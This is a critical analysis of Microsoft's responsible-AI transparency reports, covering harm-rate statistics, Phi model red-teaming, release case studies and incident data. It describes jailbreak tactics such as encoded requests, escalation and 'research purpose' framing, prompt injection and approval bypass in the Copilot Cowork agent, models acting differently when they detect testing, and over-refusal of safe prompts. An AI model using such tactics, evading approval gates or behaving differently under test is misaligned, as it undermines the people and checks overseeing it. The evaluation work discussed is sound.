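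Microsoft then improved Designer's safeguards, reran the prompts that had led to problematic images, and reported that 3.6% of the output was still problematic. It doesn't say how many images this percentage is based on. No whole number out of 33 comes to 3.6%, but 10 out of 275 does, so Microsoft may have counted the images that were acceptable the first time as still acceptable. In that case, about 10 of the original 33 failures remained, a reduction of about 70% on the prompts that Microsoft had just worked on. New prompts would have been a harder test, because engineers can fix particular examples without fixing the general problem.

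### How the automated measurements work

Red teamers can try only so many prompts by hand. To estimate how often something goes wrong, Microsoft uses what it calls a measurement pipeline, in which AI models play both the attacker and the judge. Microsoft describes it in the 2025 edition:

1. Human experts write the policies and instructions that define which content is harmful or undesirable.
2. A language model, the simulator, plays a hostile user and holds conversations with the system under test, known as the target.
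3. The target's answers form a test dataset.
4. A further model, the evaluator, reads the answers and labels them according to the experts' instructions.
5. People label answers too. Microsoft compares the evaluator's labels with theirs and improves the evaluator where necessary.
6. The pipeline calculates the share of answers that carry a harmful label.

The result is the harm rate:

harm rate = answers labeled harmful ÷ answers tested

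If 30 out of 1,000 answers are harmful, the harm rate is 3%.

In 2024, Microsoft extended the pipeline to cover false information about elections, protected material such as song lyrics and code, and images. For speech, it added a step that transcribes the audio and runs the existing tests on the text. This is a sensible way to catch harmful words, but a transcript doesn't capture tone or whether the voice resembles a real person's. For Copilot's voice feature, Microsoft also had people listen to the recordings.

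A harm rate depends on where the testers set the threshold. In the Phi-3 research, GPT-4 scored most kinds of harm from 0 (none) to 7 (severe), and the researchers calculated the share of answers that scored at or above a threshold. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 900 score 0, 60 score 1 or 2, and 40 score 3 or more. The harm rate for the same answers is 10% with a threshold of 1 and 4% with a threshold of 3. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* reports that the smallest Phi-3 model had a rate of 12.3% on jailbreaks with a threshold of 1, and 10% on summarizing harmful content with a threshold of 3. The two rates are not directly comparable because the second counts only more serious failures.

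The evaluator's mistakes matter most when harm is rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful, an evaluator that catches 90% of the harmful answers and flags 2% of the harmless ones will flag 90 harmful answers and 198 harmless ones. The measured harm rate is then 2.9%, almost three times the real rate of 1%, and about two-thirds of the flagged answers are harmless. An evaluator that misses half of the harmful answers but flags no harmless ones would report a rate of 0.5%. Comparing the evaluator's labels with human labels is the right way to find such errors, but Microsoft doesn't say in its account of the pipeline how often the two agree.

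By 2026, Microsoft had added public benchmarks on subjects such as biology research, AI agents and AI companionship to its internal testing platform. It had also automated more of the process of turning risk definitions into prompts, labels and a metric, with experts still involved. The edition's section on this work describes what Microsoft can now measure but gives no harm rates.

### The Phi "break-fix" cycle

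The Phi models best illustrate how red teaming and automated tests fit together, because Microsoft published technical papers about them as well as a case study in the 2025 edition. Their developers used a process they called a "break-fix" cycle. They collected examples of safe and unsafe behavior and trained the model on them. They then ran automated tests on several candidate versions and passed the best ones to the AI Red Team, which tried to break them. The developers used the red team's findings and the test results to identify remaining weaknesses, created new training examples to address them, and repeated the cycle.

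For Phi-3, released in April 2024, the AI Red Team imagined attackers at two levels of skill. A low-skilled attacker asks directly for harmful content, either once or over a conversation of five or eight turns in which GPT-4 plays the user. An intermediate attacker disguises requests in simple codes, copies jailbreaks from the internet, or begins with innocent questions and slowly escalates. PyRIT ran and scored much of this testing, and team members checked its scores by hand. The team also ran the same tests on comparable models from Google, Mistral and Meta. All the testing was in English.

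#### Harmful output from Phi-3

Microsoft reports in the 2025 edition that, after several rounds, the Phi-3 models generated 75% less harmful content on average. This is one of the most impressive safety figures in the series, but it is narrower than it seems.

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* compares how models with and without the safety training responded to a set of prompts from the AI Red Team. Because the team wrote these prompts to provoke harmful answers, the paper warns that the percentages in its chart are "inflated". The warning applies to the rates both before and after training, which would be lower in ordinary use. The 2025 edition's account of the result omits both the warning and the rates. A 75% reduction could mean a fall from 80% to 20% or from 4% to 1%, and in the first case the model would still fail one time in five.

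The "average" reduction also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose harmful answers fall from 80% to 8% in one category and from 10% to 4% in another, with equal numbers of prompts in each. The reductions are 90% and 60%, which average 75%, but across both categories together, harmful answers fall by 87%. The researchers plot several categories of harm, and an average could conceal one that barely improved.

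The developers wrote some of their training data to fix weaknesses that the AI Red Team had reported, then measured progress with prompts from the same team. They do not say, where they describe the comparison, whether they kept the test prompts out of training. If they trained on those prompts, part of the 75% may come from the model learning to recognize particular attacks. The result would still have some value, since those attacks exposed real weaknesses, but it would be a poor guide to how the model handles new attacks.

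It is also not entirely clear which models the figure covers. In the 2025 edition, Microsoft applies it to the Phi-3 models "including Phi 3 Vision", which accepts images, but the paper's chart is for Phi-3 language models. The result for the vision model may come from a different test.

The researchers do not state how many prompts the 75% figure is based on. If they used 40, a drop from 20 harmful answers to 5 would be a 75% reduction, but the true reduction could easily be much smaller or larger. Chance would matter very little with several thousand prompts. The description of Microsoft's internal conversation tests also omits the sample size, which makes it hard to compare models. Phi-3 models gave harmful summaries in 10.0% to 11.2% of those tests, and Meta's Llama 3 did so in 8.2%. The smallest gap, 1.8 percentage points, could easily be due to chance if the researchers tested each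 model 1,000 times, but not if they tested it 10,000 times.

The same paper reports results on XSTest, a public benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts that a model should refuse and 250 safe ones that it should answer. Because these sample sizes are known, readers can calculate margins of error. The smallest Phi-3 model refused 150 of the unsafe prompts (75%, plus or minus about six percentage points) and 58 of the safe ones (23.2%, plus or minus about five). Llama 3 refused 163 of the unsafe prompts and only 6 of the safe ones. On this test, the Phi model was much more likely than Llama 3 to refuse safe prompts and no better at refusing unsafe ones.

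A reduction in harmful output is hard to judge without knowing how many harmless requests the model also refuses, because a model that refused everything would produce no harmful output. In the 2025 report, Microsoft explains that XSTest measures refusals of both harmful and harmless requests but doesn't give the results.

#### Guessing personal traits from a voice

The other prominent Phi result concerns Phi-4 Multimodal, a model that accepts speech. Testers checked whether it would guess sensitive facts about people from their voices, which it should not do. It did so on 27% of test prompts, most often guessing a person's personality or their country or region of origin. According to Microsoft, the rate fell to 0.4% when the model was given a system safety message, a standing instruction not to make such guesses.

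The 2025 edition attributes the test to red teaming, but the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) lists it among automated evaluations and explains that GPT-4 decided whether an answer contained a guess about a sensitive trait. The technical report is more specific, and one would expect an automated test to produce a rate. The difference affects how to interpret that rate, because people who are free to change tactics might have found ways of asking that a fixed set of prompts does not contain.

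The developers also tested Qwen2-Audio, a competing model, which made such guesses on 49% of the prompts. This comparison, which Microsoft leaves out of the 2025 edition, suggests that the problem was common to models of this type and that Phi-4 had less of it.

The 2025 edition does not give the number of prompts behind the two percentages, and the technical report mentions only "our test prompts" when it gives the 27%. A single failure rounds to 0.4% only in a test of at least 223 prompts, so the test with the safety message in place must have used at least that many. The table shows what the results would mean for three possible test sizes. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals and assume that each prompt is an independent trial.

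| Number of prompts | Guesses without the message (27%) | Likely range | Guesses with the message (0.4%) | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | About 68 | 22% to 33% | 1 | 0.01% to 2.2% |
| 2,500 | 675 | 25% to 29% | 10 | 0.2% to 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 2,700 | 26% to 28% | 40 | 0.3% to 0.5% |

The safety message clearly worked on these prompts. Even if there were only 250 of them, chance could not explain a fall from about 68 guesses to one. The remaining risk is harder to estimate because Microsoft doesn't give the sample size. With only 250 prompts, the true rate with the message could be over five times as high as Microsoft reports, or far lower. Mistakes by GPT-4 add to this uncertainty. If it counted only one guess in a test that small but missed one or two others, including them would double or triple the rate.

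The 0.4% figure also applies only when the message is present. Microsoft released Phi-4 Multimodal for anyone to download, and developers who run it themselves can write their own instructions or use none. The 27% figure is therefore a better estimate for the model without the message, and the 0.4% figure for a product whose developer follows Microsoft's advice. Microsoft does not say in the case study whether testers tried to persuade the model to ignore the message, which would have been useful to know because the same models proved vulnerable to persuasion.

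### Microsoft's own research on such numbers

Some of the strongest reasons for caution about these figures come from Microsoft's own Sociotechnical Alignment Center, a group of researchers and linguists. The group argues that testing generative AI resembles measurement in the social sciences, because concepts such as "hateful" or "unfair" are complicated and people disagree about them. It therefore wants testers to define a concept in detail before they collect prompts, label answers and calculate a metric, and to check at every step whether they are measuring what they intended.

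In the 2026 edition, Microsoft says the center has found significant gaps in the validity of common red-teaming metrics and of tests in which one AI system judges another. It also says that common approaches can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. It cites the papers *Comparison requires valid measurement*, which deals with comparisons of attack success rates, and *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

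The concern about comparisons applies to the Phi results because each one compares results before and after training, with and without a message, or between models. The percentages are comparable only if the prompts, the definition of harm and the judge stayed the same. Microsoft's researchers seem to have met these conditions fairly well within each test. But the Phi-3 and Phi-4 tests are unrelated, so comparing the 75% figure for Phi-3 with the fall from 27% to 0.4% for Phi-4, a reduction of almost 99%, doesn't show that Microsoft's safeguards improved.

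The concern about AI judges also applies here, because GPT-4 was the judge in the voice test and in Microsoft's internal tests of Phi-3. Microsoft usually checks such judgments against human labels, but this works best when the humans agree. If careful reviewers split evenly on whether a joke is hateful, any verdict from the evaluator will contradict half of them. A published harm rate would be easier to interpret if Microsoft also reported how often its human reviewers disagreed with one another.

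Microsoft researchers also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, change their behavior when they detect a test. According to Microsoft, the models were more likely to comply with harmful requests when a prompt made the situation seem hypothetical or free of consequences. A test that looks artificial could therefore make a model seem more dangerous than it is in use, though with other models or prompts it might make a model seem safer than it is.

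Microsoft's internal conversation tests for Phi-3 contained prompts of this sort, including hypothetical scenarios and requests for harmful content "for a research purpose", because these made the model more likely to respond. This is a legitimate way to look for weaknesses, since real attackers use the same trick, but it is another reason not to treat the resulting rates as estimates of everyday behavior. The Phi-3 models were not reasoning models, so the finding may not apply to them in the same form. It is more relevant to MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model in the 2026 edition. Microsoft lists the risks its developers looked for, but does not say there whether they checked if the model could detect that it was being tested.

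Microsoft has put some of this research into practice. In June 2026 it released ASSERT, an open-source tool that builds on the center's framework and turns a written rule for an AI system into test cases and scores. The tool tracks versions of the prompts and scoring methods so that an auditor can rerun a test and compare the results. The transparency reports show less of this care. The 2025 edition appeared before much of this research, but it could still have included the warning about inflated percentages from the Microsoft researchers' paper. The 2026 edition describes the research but avoids the problem by publishing almost no test results. Elsewhere it warns that a chart of incident reports is "directional rather than precise", so Microsoft evidently doesn't consider such cautions too technical for its readers. If Microsoft published even one ASSERT test of its own products, with the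 prompts and scores, outsiders could repeat the measurement.

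## Case studies of individual releases

The 2026 edition describes how Microsoft teams tested and changed a few products before launch, though it contains almost no test results. It includes three full release case studies: one on the image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, one on an office agent called Copilot Cowork, and one on Copilot Health, a section of the Copilot assistant for health questions. Each describes how a team mapped and measured the risks, added safeguards and released the product. Because the products are named, readers can compare some of the case studies with Microsoft's documents for users, which contain important details that the case studies omit.

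### MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2

MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2 both generate images from written descriptions. Microsoft launched MAI-Image-1 in fall 2025. By November 4, it was offering the model in Bing Image Creator alongside DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o, according to Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025). MAI-Image-2 followed in spring 2026.

The developers concentrated on explicit violence, nudity and child safety. They started with the training data, filtering out material such as explicit violence and images of child sexual abuse, so that the models would be less likely to learn to depict these things realistically. They then tested MAI-Image-1 in five steps:

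| Step | What the team tested | What Microsoft says it found | What the team changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The raw model, with no outside filters | A "limited set" of harmful or unsuitable images in response to hostile prompts, especially jailbreaks | Nothing yet, since this was the baseline |
| 2 | The model with filters on prompts and images | "Strong baseline performance", with some difficult cases left over | A tool that rewrites users' prompts added some protection |
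| 3 | The filtered system, on Microsoft's own hostile prompts | A "small subset" of images that needed a closer look, mostly mild or ambiguous | Added more safety detectors |
| 4 | The improved filters, on a public benchmarking platform | The filters blocked more images, and the remaining cases were highly ambiguous | No change described |
| 5 | Child safety | The model could add children whom a prompt only implied, as in "people jumping on a trampoline" | Made the filter stricter, which also blocked some harmless images |

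Testing the raw model first was sensible because it showed the team how much the product's safety depended on the filters. But Microsoft gives no figures for any of the five steps. "Strong baseline performance" could mean that the filters stopped 90% of harmful images or 99.9% of them. If hostile prompts produced 10,000 harmful images without filters, 1,000 would get through at the lower rate and 10 at the higher. Microsoft also doesn't name the benchmarking platform, so outsiders can't repeat that test.

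The fifth step involves the clearest trade-off in the three cases. A filter of this kind typically gives each prompt or image a risk score and blocks anything above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous images, but also more innocent ones, such as a family on a beach. Microsoft accepted this because mistakes about child safety are so serious. That seems right, but readers can't tell whether the share of harmless requests blocked rose from, say, 1% to 2% or from 1% to 20%.

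MAI-Image-2 used the same basic filters. By then, the team had built an automated platform for testing image safety, and people also reviewed more than 2,000 images by hand. Microsoft says that "only a very small number" were potentially harmful and that these were ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Further tests produced such images only occasionally, which Microsoft interpreted as random variation rather than a predictable failure. The filters blocked all sexualized content involving children. Microsoft rated the model's risk as "low" and kept the existing safeguards.

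The 2,000 images are the only measured quantity in this account, and they are weaker evidence than they seem. The "very small number" of harmful images could be 2 (0.1%) or 20 (1%). Even if none had been harmful, the true rate could be as high as about 0.15%, or 1,500 per million images. The choice of prompts matters more than the sample size. The images came from private benchmarking, and Microsoft doesn't describe the prompts. If the prompts were ordinary requests, the sample is some evidence of what happens in everyday use but very little evidence of what a determined attacker could get. Microsoft also doesn't report how many attempts to produce sexualized images of children the filters blocked.

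#### What the model card adds

Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) fills part of this gap by describing AI Red Team work that the case study doesn't mention. The team attacked the model in eight categories of harm, using methods from simple requests to advanced attacks, in the same kind of break-fix cycle that Microsoft used for the Phi models. Microsoft dated the card March 18, one day before it released the model on MAI Playground, a public test site.

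According to the card, the number of findings "decreased significantly", and the remaining ones generally took moderate to high effort to reproduce. This is compatible with a "low" rating, since a product can be safe for most people and still have weaknesses a skilled attacker can exploit. But it is less reassuring than the case study, where the only remaining problems are ambiguous images that appear at random. The 2026 edition omits the fact that testers could still reproduce some failures after the fixes.

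The card has no safety figures either. Microsoft doesn't name the eight categories or state how many findings there were before and after the fixes, although it must have counted them to know that the number fell. The card is much more precise about image quality. Human raters compared images from different models, and Microsoft converted their choices into Elo scores, which were first used to rate chess players. MAI-Image-2 scored 1190, plus or minus 8, and MAI-Image-1 scored 1093, plus or minus 4. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 97 points means that raters would prefer the newer model about 64% of the time. The card breaks this result down into seven kinds of image, such as portraits and cartoons, and it had room for a similar breakdown of the red-team findings.

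The case study and the card also apply to particular versions and settings. The AI Red Team concentrated on the safeguards in Microsoft's own products. Before offering MAI-Image-2 to outside developers on its Foundry platform, Microsoft ran separate tests and added filters, including stricter ones for images involving children. In Bing Image Creator, it also uses standing instructions to steer the model and automated judges to check finished images. The models also change quickly. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026), dated June 2, describes a successor that can edit existing images. Editing creates risks that tests with written prompts don't cover, such as altering a photograph of a real person. The 2026 transparency report came out three months later, but its case study covers no model after MAI-Image-2.

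### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is an agent that carries out tasks in Microsoft 365, the company's suite of workplace software. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and Cowork can send emails with attachments, schedule meetings and manage a calendar. Its mistakes are more serious than a chatbot's because an email sent to the wrong person is hard to take back.

Microsoft says Cowork qualified for a Sensitive Uses review because of its agentic capabilities, although none of the three published criteria mentions autonomy. Cowork may have met the criterion on life opportunities, since an agent with access to workplace files could affect somebody's job. Or Microsoft may now routinely send capable agents to this review. If so, part of the growth in Sensitive Uses cases, more than 30% of which involve agents, would come from broader review rules rather than more dangerous products. The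 case study doesn't include enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

The Sensitive Uses team worked with the AI Red Team and identified three groups of risks:

- attacks, both through jailbreaks and through prompt injection
- harmful content
- poor accuracy and robustness

The product team then built its own tests to see whether Cowork resisted attacks, avoided harmful output, stuck to its task and relied on relevant material. Microsoft summarizes the results in one sentence, stating that they "showed a higher degree of resistance across these risk areas while maintaining performance".

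That sentence has no baseline. Cowork may have been more resistant than an earlier version, the same version without safeguards, or another product. The description would fit a fall in successful attacks from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 0.1%. For an agent that can send email, a 20% success rate would be alarming, while 0.1% would be fairly good.

The safeguards are easier to assess because Microsoft describes what they do. Cowork has only the user's permissions, so it cannot open files that the user couldn't open. This protects an organization less when the user is a senior manager with access to almost everything. Cowork also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected characteristics. It warns the user when it suspects a prompt injection, and it labels its output so that recipients know AI helped write it.

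#### How the approval gate works

The most important safeguard is that Cowork asks before it sends or changes anything. The one exception Microsoft mentions in the case study is when the user already gave permission in the initial instructions. If a user writes "draft a reply to Anna and send it", Cowork may therefore send the reply without showing it first.

Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork, a guide for customers, explains the gate in more detail. Before a sensitive action, Cowork pauses and shows a preview, which includes a risk level if the action is medium or high risk. The user can approve the action, cancel it, or choose "Don't ask again", which stops Cowork from asking about similar actions for the rest of the conversation. Someone who chooses this after checking one harmless email may not be shown a preview of the next one. Microsoft described the same three choices in an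 FAQ during Cowork's preview release.

The card and the case study don't quite match. The card says the approval system ensures that "no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent", but doesn't mention the exception for initial instructions. Its claim holds only if blanket permission, given before the user has seen a message, counts as explicit consent. The card also doesn't explain what happens when one of Cowork's scheduled tasks, such as a weekly status report, needs approval while the user is away. The case study doesn't mention an outside finding, relayed during the preview by the programmer Simon Willison in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026), that Cowork could send some messages without approval.

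The case study presents the gate as simpler and stricter than it is, but the gate is still useful with these exceptions. An agent that asked permission for every small step would be slow, and people who see too many questions tend to approve them without reading. Limiting "Don't ask again" to one conversation is a reasonable compromise.

According to the card, Cowork runs on another company's models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which the case study doesn't name. Some of Cowork's resistance to attacks therefore probably comes from Anthropic's training, and Microsoft refers readers to Anthropic's documents for the models' known limitations. Microsoft lists nine kinds of safety test in the card, including whether testers could trick Cowork into emailing the wrong people or bypassing approval, but again gives no results. It also warns that it does not validate the custom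 skills that customers write for Cowork and that other companies supply some of the plugins, so the product a customer uses may behave differently from the one Microsoft tested.

#### The phased release

Microsoft released Cowork in late March 2026 to members of Frontier, its early-access program, and to customers generally in June. Microsoft says the preview limited exposure while the team collected feedback, found real-world problems and checked that the safeguards worked. A gradual release is good practice for an agent, since office workers will give it instructions that no tester thought of. But Microsoft doesn't mention any problems the preview uncovered or any changes that resulted, so readers can't tell whether the delay of more than two months made the product safer.

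### Copilot Health

People ask more than 50 million health questions a day across Microsoft's consumer products, including Bing and Copilot. Copilot Health gives them a separate space to ask these questions and, if they wish, add medical records and wearable data. It also went through a Sensitive Uses review, since bad medical advice can injure people.

The two risks Microsoft names are that Copilot Health might not base an answer on credible health sources and that it might answer without knowing enough about the person. Microsoft's example of missing context is a user who asks about mild calf pain but does not mention a recent long-haul flight. After such a flight, the pain could be a sign of a blood clot, so an answer about strained muscles could be dangerous for this user even if it is accurate in general.

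The team designed a safeguard for each risk. It used the US National Academy of Medicine's independently published framework to identify credible sources. Copilot Health also shows Harvard Health information cards for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. It asks follow-up questions to fill in missing context, such as how severe a symptom is or how long it has lasted. These safeguards fit the risks well, but they don't guarantee a good answer, because the model can still misapply a reliable source or fail to ask about a relevant detail, such as a recent flight.

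Clinical and safety experts helped design large-scale automated tests, and red teamers looked for unusual failures. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, together with members of the public, judged the product's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. Microsoft does not report what the clinicians concluded, how many answers they rated or what share they found unsafe. It also doesn't say whether the team changed anything because of their judgments.

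The team could measure the second risk fairly easily by preparing 1,000 conversations, each missing one vital fact, and counting how often Copilot Health asks for it. The team could also count the unnecessary questions the product asks, because users may give up if there are too many. Microsoft doesn't discuss this trade-off between catching missing facts and keeping users.

In its summary of the year's risk management, Microsoft says it used "a new external testing framework for Copilot Health", but the case study doesn't identify one. The testing framework is probably not the National Academy's, which is for judging sources. Neither of the two named risks concerns privacy, even though the product can hold medical records. Microsoft introduces the risks with the word "including", so the review may well have covered privacy, but the case study doesn't describe how.

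In May 2026, Microsoft released Copilot Health to selected users in the United States aged 18 and over. Microsoft says this group matched the people in its earlier user research. Limiting the release this way was careful, since the team had less evidence about how children or people in other health systems would use the product. The case study ends there and doesn't include anything Microsoft learned from the first users.

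### What the cases add to the counts

The case studies provide some evidence that a review changes products, which the counts cannot provide. The image team added detectors after its own prompts exposed weak spots, and later accepted more false alarms to protect children. The Copilot Health team connected each safeguard to a risk it had already named. This order matters because a company that wrote its safeguards first and looked for risks afterwards would probably produce a less specific account.

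Outsiders can also check many of the safeguards. A Cowork customer can see whether the approval window appears, and a Copilot Health user can ask about a common condition and look for a Harvard Health card. Nobody outside Microsoft can check the test result that a "very small number" of images were harmful. The case studies are therefore best supported where they describe safeguards and weakest where they report test results.

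The 2024 case on Microsoft Designer and the 2025 case on the Phi models each gave a failure rate before and after a new safeguard. Those figures have serious limits, but readers can at least identify the limits and argue about them. None of the three full release cases in the 2026 edition gives such a rate.

The 2026 edition has four more case studies, about AI that Microsoft uses itself, and three of them do include figures on benefits or use. In early studies, developers using GitHub Copilot finished certain coding tasks 55% faster. Human resources teams using Copilot handled 20% more cases, and 72% of their advisers used it each month. An agent for licensing questions answers more than 1,000 a week. Microsoft doesn't report how many of those answers were wrong, or how often an adviser had to correct a draft. Those figures would be at least as relevant in a report on responsible AI, and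 the teams that monitor these tools may already have some of them.

### Which releases Microsoft chose

Microsoft's *Principles and approach*, a page on its website, presents four more cases from the 2026 edition: long-term memory for agents that developers build on Foundry, memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a small model called Fara-7B that operates a computer, and Browse with Copilot, which carries out tasks on websites. The memory feature in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which keeps information about a user from one conversation to the next, went through a Sensitive Uses review. For Browse with Copilot, the team identified prompt injection and privacy as risks, staged realistic attacks, added several layers of protection, and released it first as a preview.

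All seven accounts end in a release. Designer, the Phi models and the web search controls in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which earlier editions covered as cases, also reached users. The 2026 edition doesn't name any release that Microsoft stopped. The closest it comes is a rule for the Ask Microsoft agent, which answers customers' questions on the company's websites. The teams behind the agent run automated tests of accuracy and safety and "halt deployment if quality bars are not met". Microsoft doesn't say whether they have ever done so.

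In the launch post for the 2024 edition, Microsoft says its case studies "illustrate" how it applies its policies to releases. That description is fair, but illustrations shouldn't be treated as a representative sample. Microsoft doesn't explain how it picks them, and it has an incentive to prefer cases in which the process worked. Even a random selection this small would reveal little. If reviewers had handled 5% of all releases badly, seven releases drawn at random would include none of the bad ones about 70% of the time. Because Microsoft chooses the cases, a bad one is presumably even less likely to appear.

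Microsoft has understandable reasons to leave out a product that failed its review. Describing it might embarrass a team that behaved well by submitting its idea, or show attackers a weakness that other products share. Microsoft could avoid most of these problems by not naming the product. A page on the risk that reviewers found, the safeguards that proved insufficient and who made the final decision would be better evidence that reviewers can reject a product than a page on another successful launch.

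## Incident data and what others reported

The case studies end soon after release, when people outside Microsoft start to find problems that its testers missed. Many of these problems reach the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which investigates reported flaws in Microsoft products. The 2026 edition has figures on the center's work in 2025. Researchers and journalists have also described several Copilot flaws, so readers can compare some known events with what Microsoft reports.

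### How a report becomes a case

Microsoft describes the process in the 2025 edition:

1. Automated monitoring picks up a problem, an employee reports it (anonymously, if they prefer), or an outside researcher submits it through the MSRC's portal.
2. Expert teams assess the report. The MSRC uses a published severity list, the "bug bar", to judge how serious it is.
3. If the problem warrants an incident response, specialists assemble a team to limit the damage, find the cause and handle communication. Major incidents can also involve crisis managers and forensic investigators.
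4. The team reviews what happened. Microsoft uses the findings to improve its products and revise its policies, including the bug bar.

When Microsoft confirms a flaw in one AI service, it also opens cases for other services that use similar models. This is a good rule because a trick that works on one service may well work on another. In 2025, Microsoft wrote standard response plans for 13 topics, which its teams practice in drills.

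Microsoft uses three terms here without defining them. A submission seems to be anything that reaches the MSRC, a case a submission that gets a full investigation, and an incident an event serious enough to need a coordinated response. The 2026 edition has figures for submissions and cases but none for incidents. The 2025 edition makes a strong claim about incidents, but its account of them has no figures.

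### The bug bar

In August 2023, Microsoft added a severity list for AI to the ones it already had for ordinary software. The new list was meant to cover kinds of flaws that arise specifically from using AI, according to Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023).

Microsoft rates the severity of security flaws on the current list from low to critical. For prompt injection, the rating depends on what the attacker gains and what the victim has to do. An attack that steals another user's data is critical if it works without any action by the user, and "important", one level lower, if the user has to click on something. For attacks that reconstruct a model's training data, the rating depends on how confidential the data is. Getting a product to reveal its standing instructions does not count as a vulnerability.

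The Microsoft Security Response Center does not rate the severity of harmful content. It only decides whether a report is in scope, using eleven categories that range from offensive language to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the published list, a report of a chatbot swearing could therefore get the same label as a report of one explaining how to make a nerve agent, although Microsoft would presumably treat the second far more urgently.

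Several definitions are also narrow. Content about weapons counts only if it includes information not readily available to the public. False content falls under "information integrity" only if someone intended to deceive. A chatbot's accidental error about the dose of a medicine does not clearly fit any of the eleven categories, though Microsoft says the list isn't exhaustive. The MSRC also cannot accept reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which people have to send through other channels. Its figures therefore leave out those reports and probably include few of the accidental errors that ordinary users encounter.

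### The claim that no incident came from a malfunction

In the 2025 edition, Microsoft lists what it learned from the previous year's incidents. It says that "no incident-level events in 2024 were a result of AI system malfunctions" or of problems that arose during benign use. Every incident involved people trying to get around security measures or misuse Microsoft's products.

The edition describes one such case in detail. An international group collected customers' login details from public websites and used them to get into generative AI services. The group altered what the services could do, then resold access along with instructions for making harmful content. Microsoft went to court, cut off the group's access and seized one of its websites. In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the main developers of the group's tools.

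How much the claim shows about reliability depends almost entirely on what Microsoft counts as an incident. Copilot and similar products certainly gave some users wrong answers in 2024, as every chatbot did, so the claim can be true only if such failures fell below Microsoft's threshold. Excluding a single wrong answer may be reasonable, but Microsoft doesn't say how many people a malfunction must affect, or how badly, before it counts as an incident.

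The process may also favor security events over malfunctions. Microsoft built its AI incident response on two decades of software security practice, where the usual danger is an attacker. Product teams have their own processes for collecting user feedback and fixing problems after release. A malfunction could go through those channels and never reach the people who declare incidents.

How informative Microsoft's claim is also depends on the number of incidents. If one incident in ten normally comes from a malfunction, a company with five incidents in a year would still have a 59% chance of seeing none caused by a malfunction, so the claim would be nearly worthless. With 50 incidents, that chance would fall to about 0.5%, and the claim would be informative.

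Finally, attacks and malfunctions overlap. Prompt injection needs an attacker, but it works only because the system follows text it should have ignored. Microsoft can therefore truthfully say that every incident involved malicious use, even if the AI also failed in every one. The 2026 edition doesn't repeat the claim or make a similar one for 2025.

### Submissions and cases in 2025

Microsoft says the MSRC received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and that more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. A chart divides the cases into 13 categories. Microsoft doesn't define the categories, so the table gives their usual meanings in software security, or the most likely meanings for those specific to AI. The last column shows how many cases each share would represent if there had been exactly 600.

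| Category | Likely meaning | Share | Cases out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a vulnerability | The problem falls outside the bug bar | 28.0% | 168 |
| Information disclosure | Someone can see data they should not see | 21.3% | 128 |
| AI-derived harm | An AI system produces harmful content or behavior | 13.0% | 78 |
| Spoofing | An attacker can pretend to be someone else | 7.8% | 47 |
| Not a safety harm | The reported output does not count as harmful | 7.4% | 44 |
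| Elevation of privilege | An attacker can gain extra permissions | 5.6% | 34 |
| Remote code execution | An attacker can run code on someone else's system | 5.0% | 30 |
| No repro | Investigators could not reproduce the problem | 4.5% | 27 |
| Defense in depth | An extra layer of protection has a weakness | 2.7% | 16 |
| Tampering | An attacker can change data | 2.1% | 13 |
| Security feature bypass | An attacker can get around a protection | 1.9% | 11 |
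| Denial of service | An attacker can make a service unavailable | 0.6% | 4 |
| Repudiation | Someone can act without leaving proof | 0.1% | 1 |

About 40% of the cases were not a vulnerability, not a safety harm or not reproducible. This is a high share for reports that had already passed a first filter, but the reporters were not necessarily careless. Someone who extracts a product's standing instructions, for example, may have found something real that Microsoft has decided not to treat as a flaw. Microsoft attributes the 28% to "ongoing learning" about the scope of the bug bar. It gives no examples of rejected reports, so outsiders cannot judge whether that scope is sensible.

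Conventional security problems, including information disclosure and repudiation, made up about 47% of the cases, more than three times the share for AI-derived harm. This probably reflects who uses the MSRC more than which problems are most common. Its portal is for researchers, and most of them look for security flaws. A user who has become emotionally dependent on a chatbot is unlikely to file a report there.

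#### How exact the shares are

Microsoft warns in an endnote that the case data is "inherently noisy" and that individual records may contain mistakes or gaps. It considers the data representative enough to show overall trends but asks readers to treat the results as directional. The gap between 28% and 13% is therefore probably real, though the difference between 5.6% and 5.0% is too small to be meaningful.

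The arithmetic supports the warning. If each case has one label, a single case can round to 0.1% only if there were at least 667 cases. No total between 601 and 699 produces all thirteen percentages, and the smallest that does, with whole numbers of cases that add up correctly, is 807. Perhaps some cases have more than one label, the chart covers more cases than the text, or some of the percentages are slightly wrong. With 667 to 807 cases, AI-derived harm would account for about 87 to 105, not 78.

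#### Whether all 11,000 submissions concern AI

Microsoft does not say that the 11,000 submissions were all about AI. The MSRC handles flaws in Windows and many other products, and the "Bug Bar" link in this passage leads to Microsoft's severity list for Windows. The total could therefore include every submission the MSRC received.

Some evidence also supports the narrower reading. Right after giving the two figures, Microsoft says the most frequent subjects of "these submissions" were malicious use, CBRN risks and command injection. CBRN risks would be a strange leading subject for reports about all of Microsoft's software. But "these submissions" could mean only the 600 or so that became cases.

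If all 11,000 reports were about AI, the MSRC fully investigated about one in 18. If they covered every product, the number of AI reports is unknown, so nobody can calculate how many the center set aside. Until Microsoft says which is true, the 11,000 shouldn't be treated as a count of reported AI problems.

#### Reports about weapons

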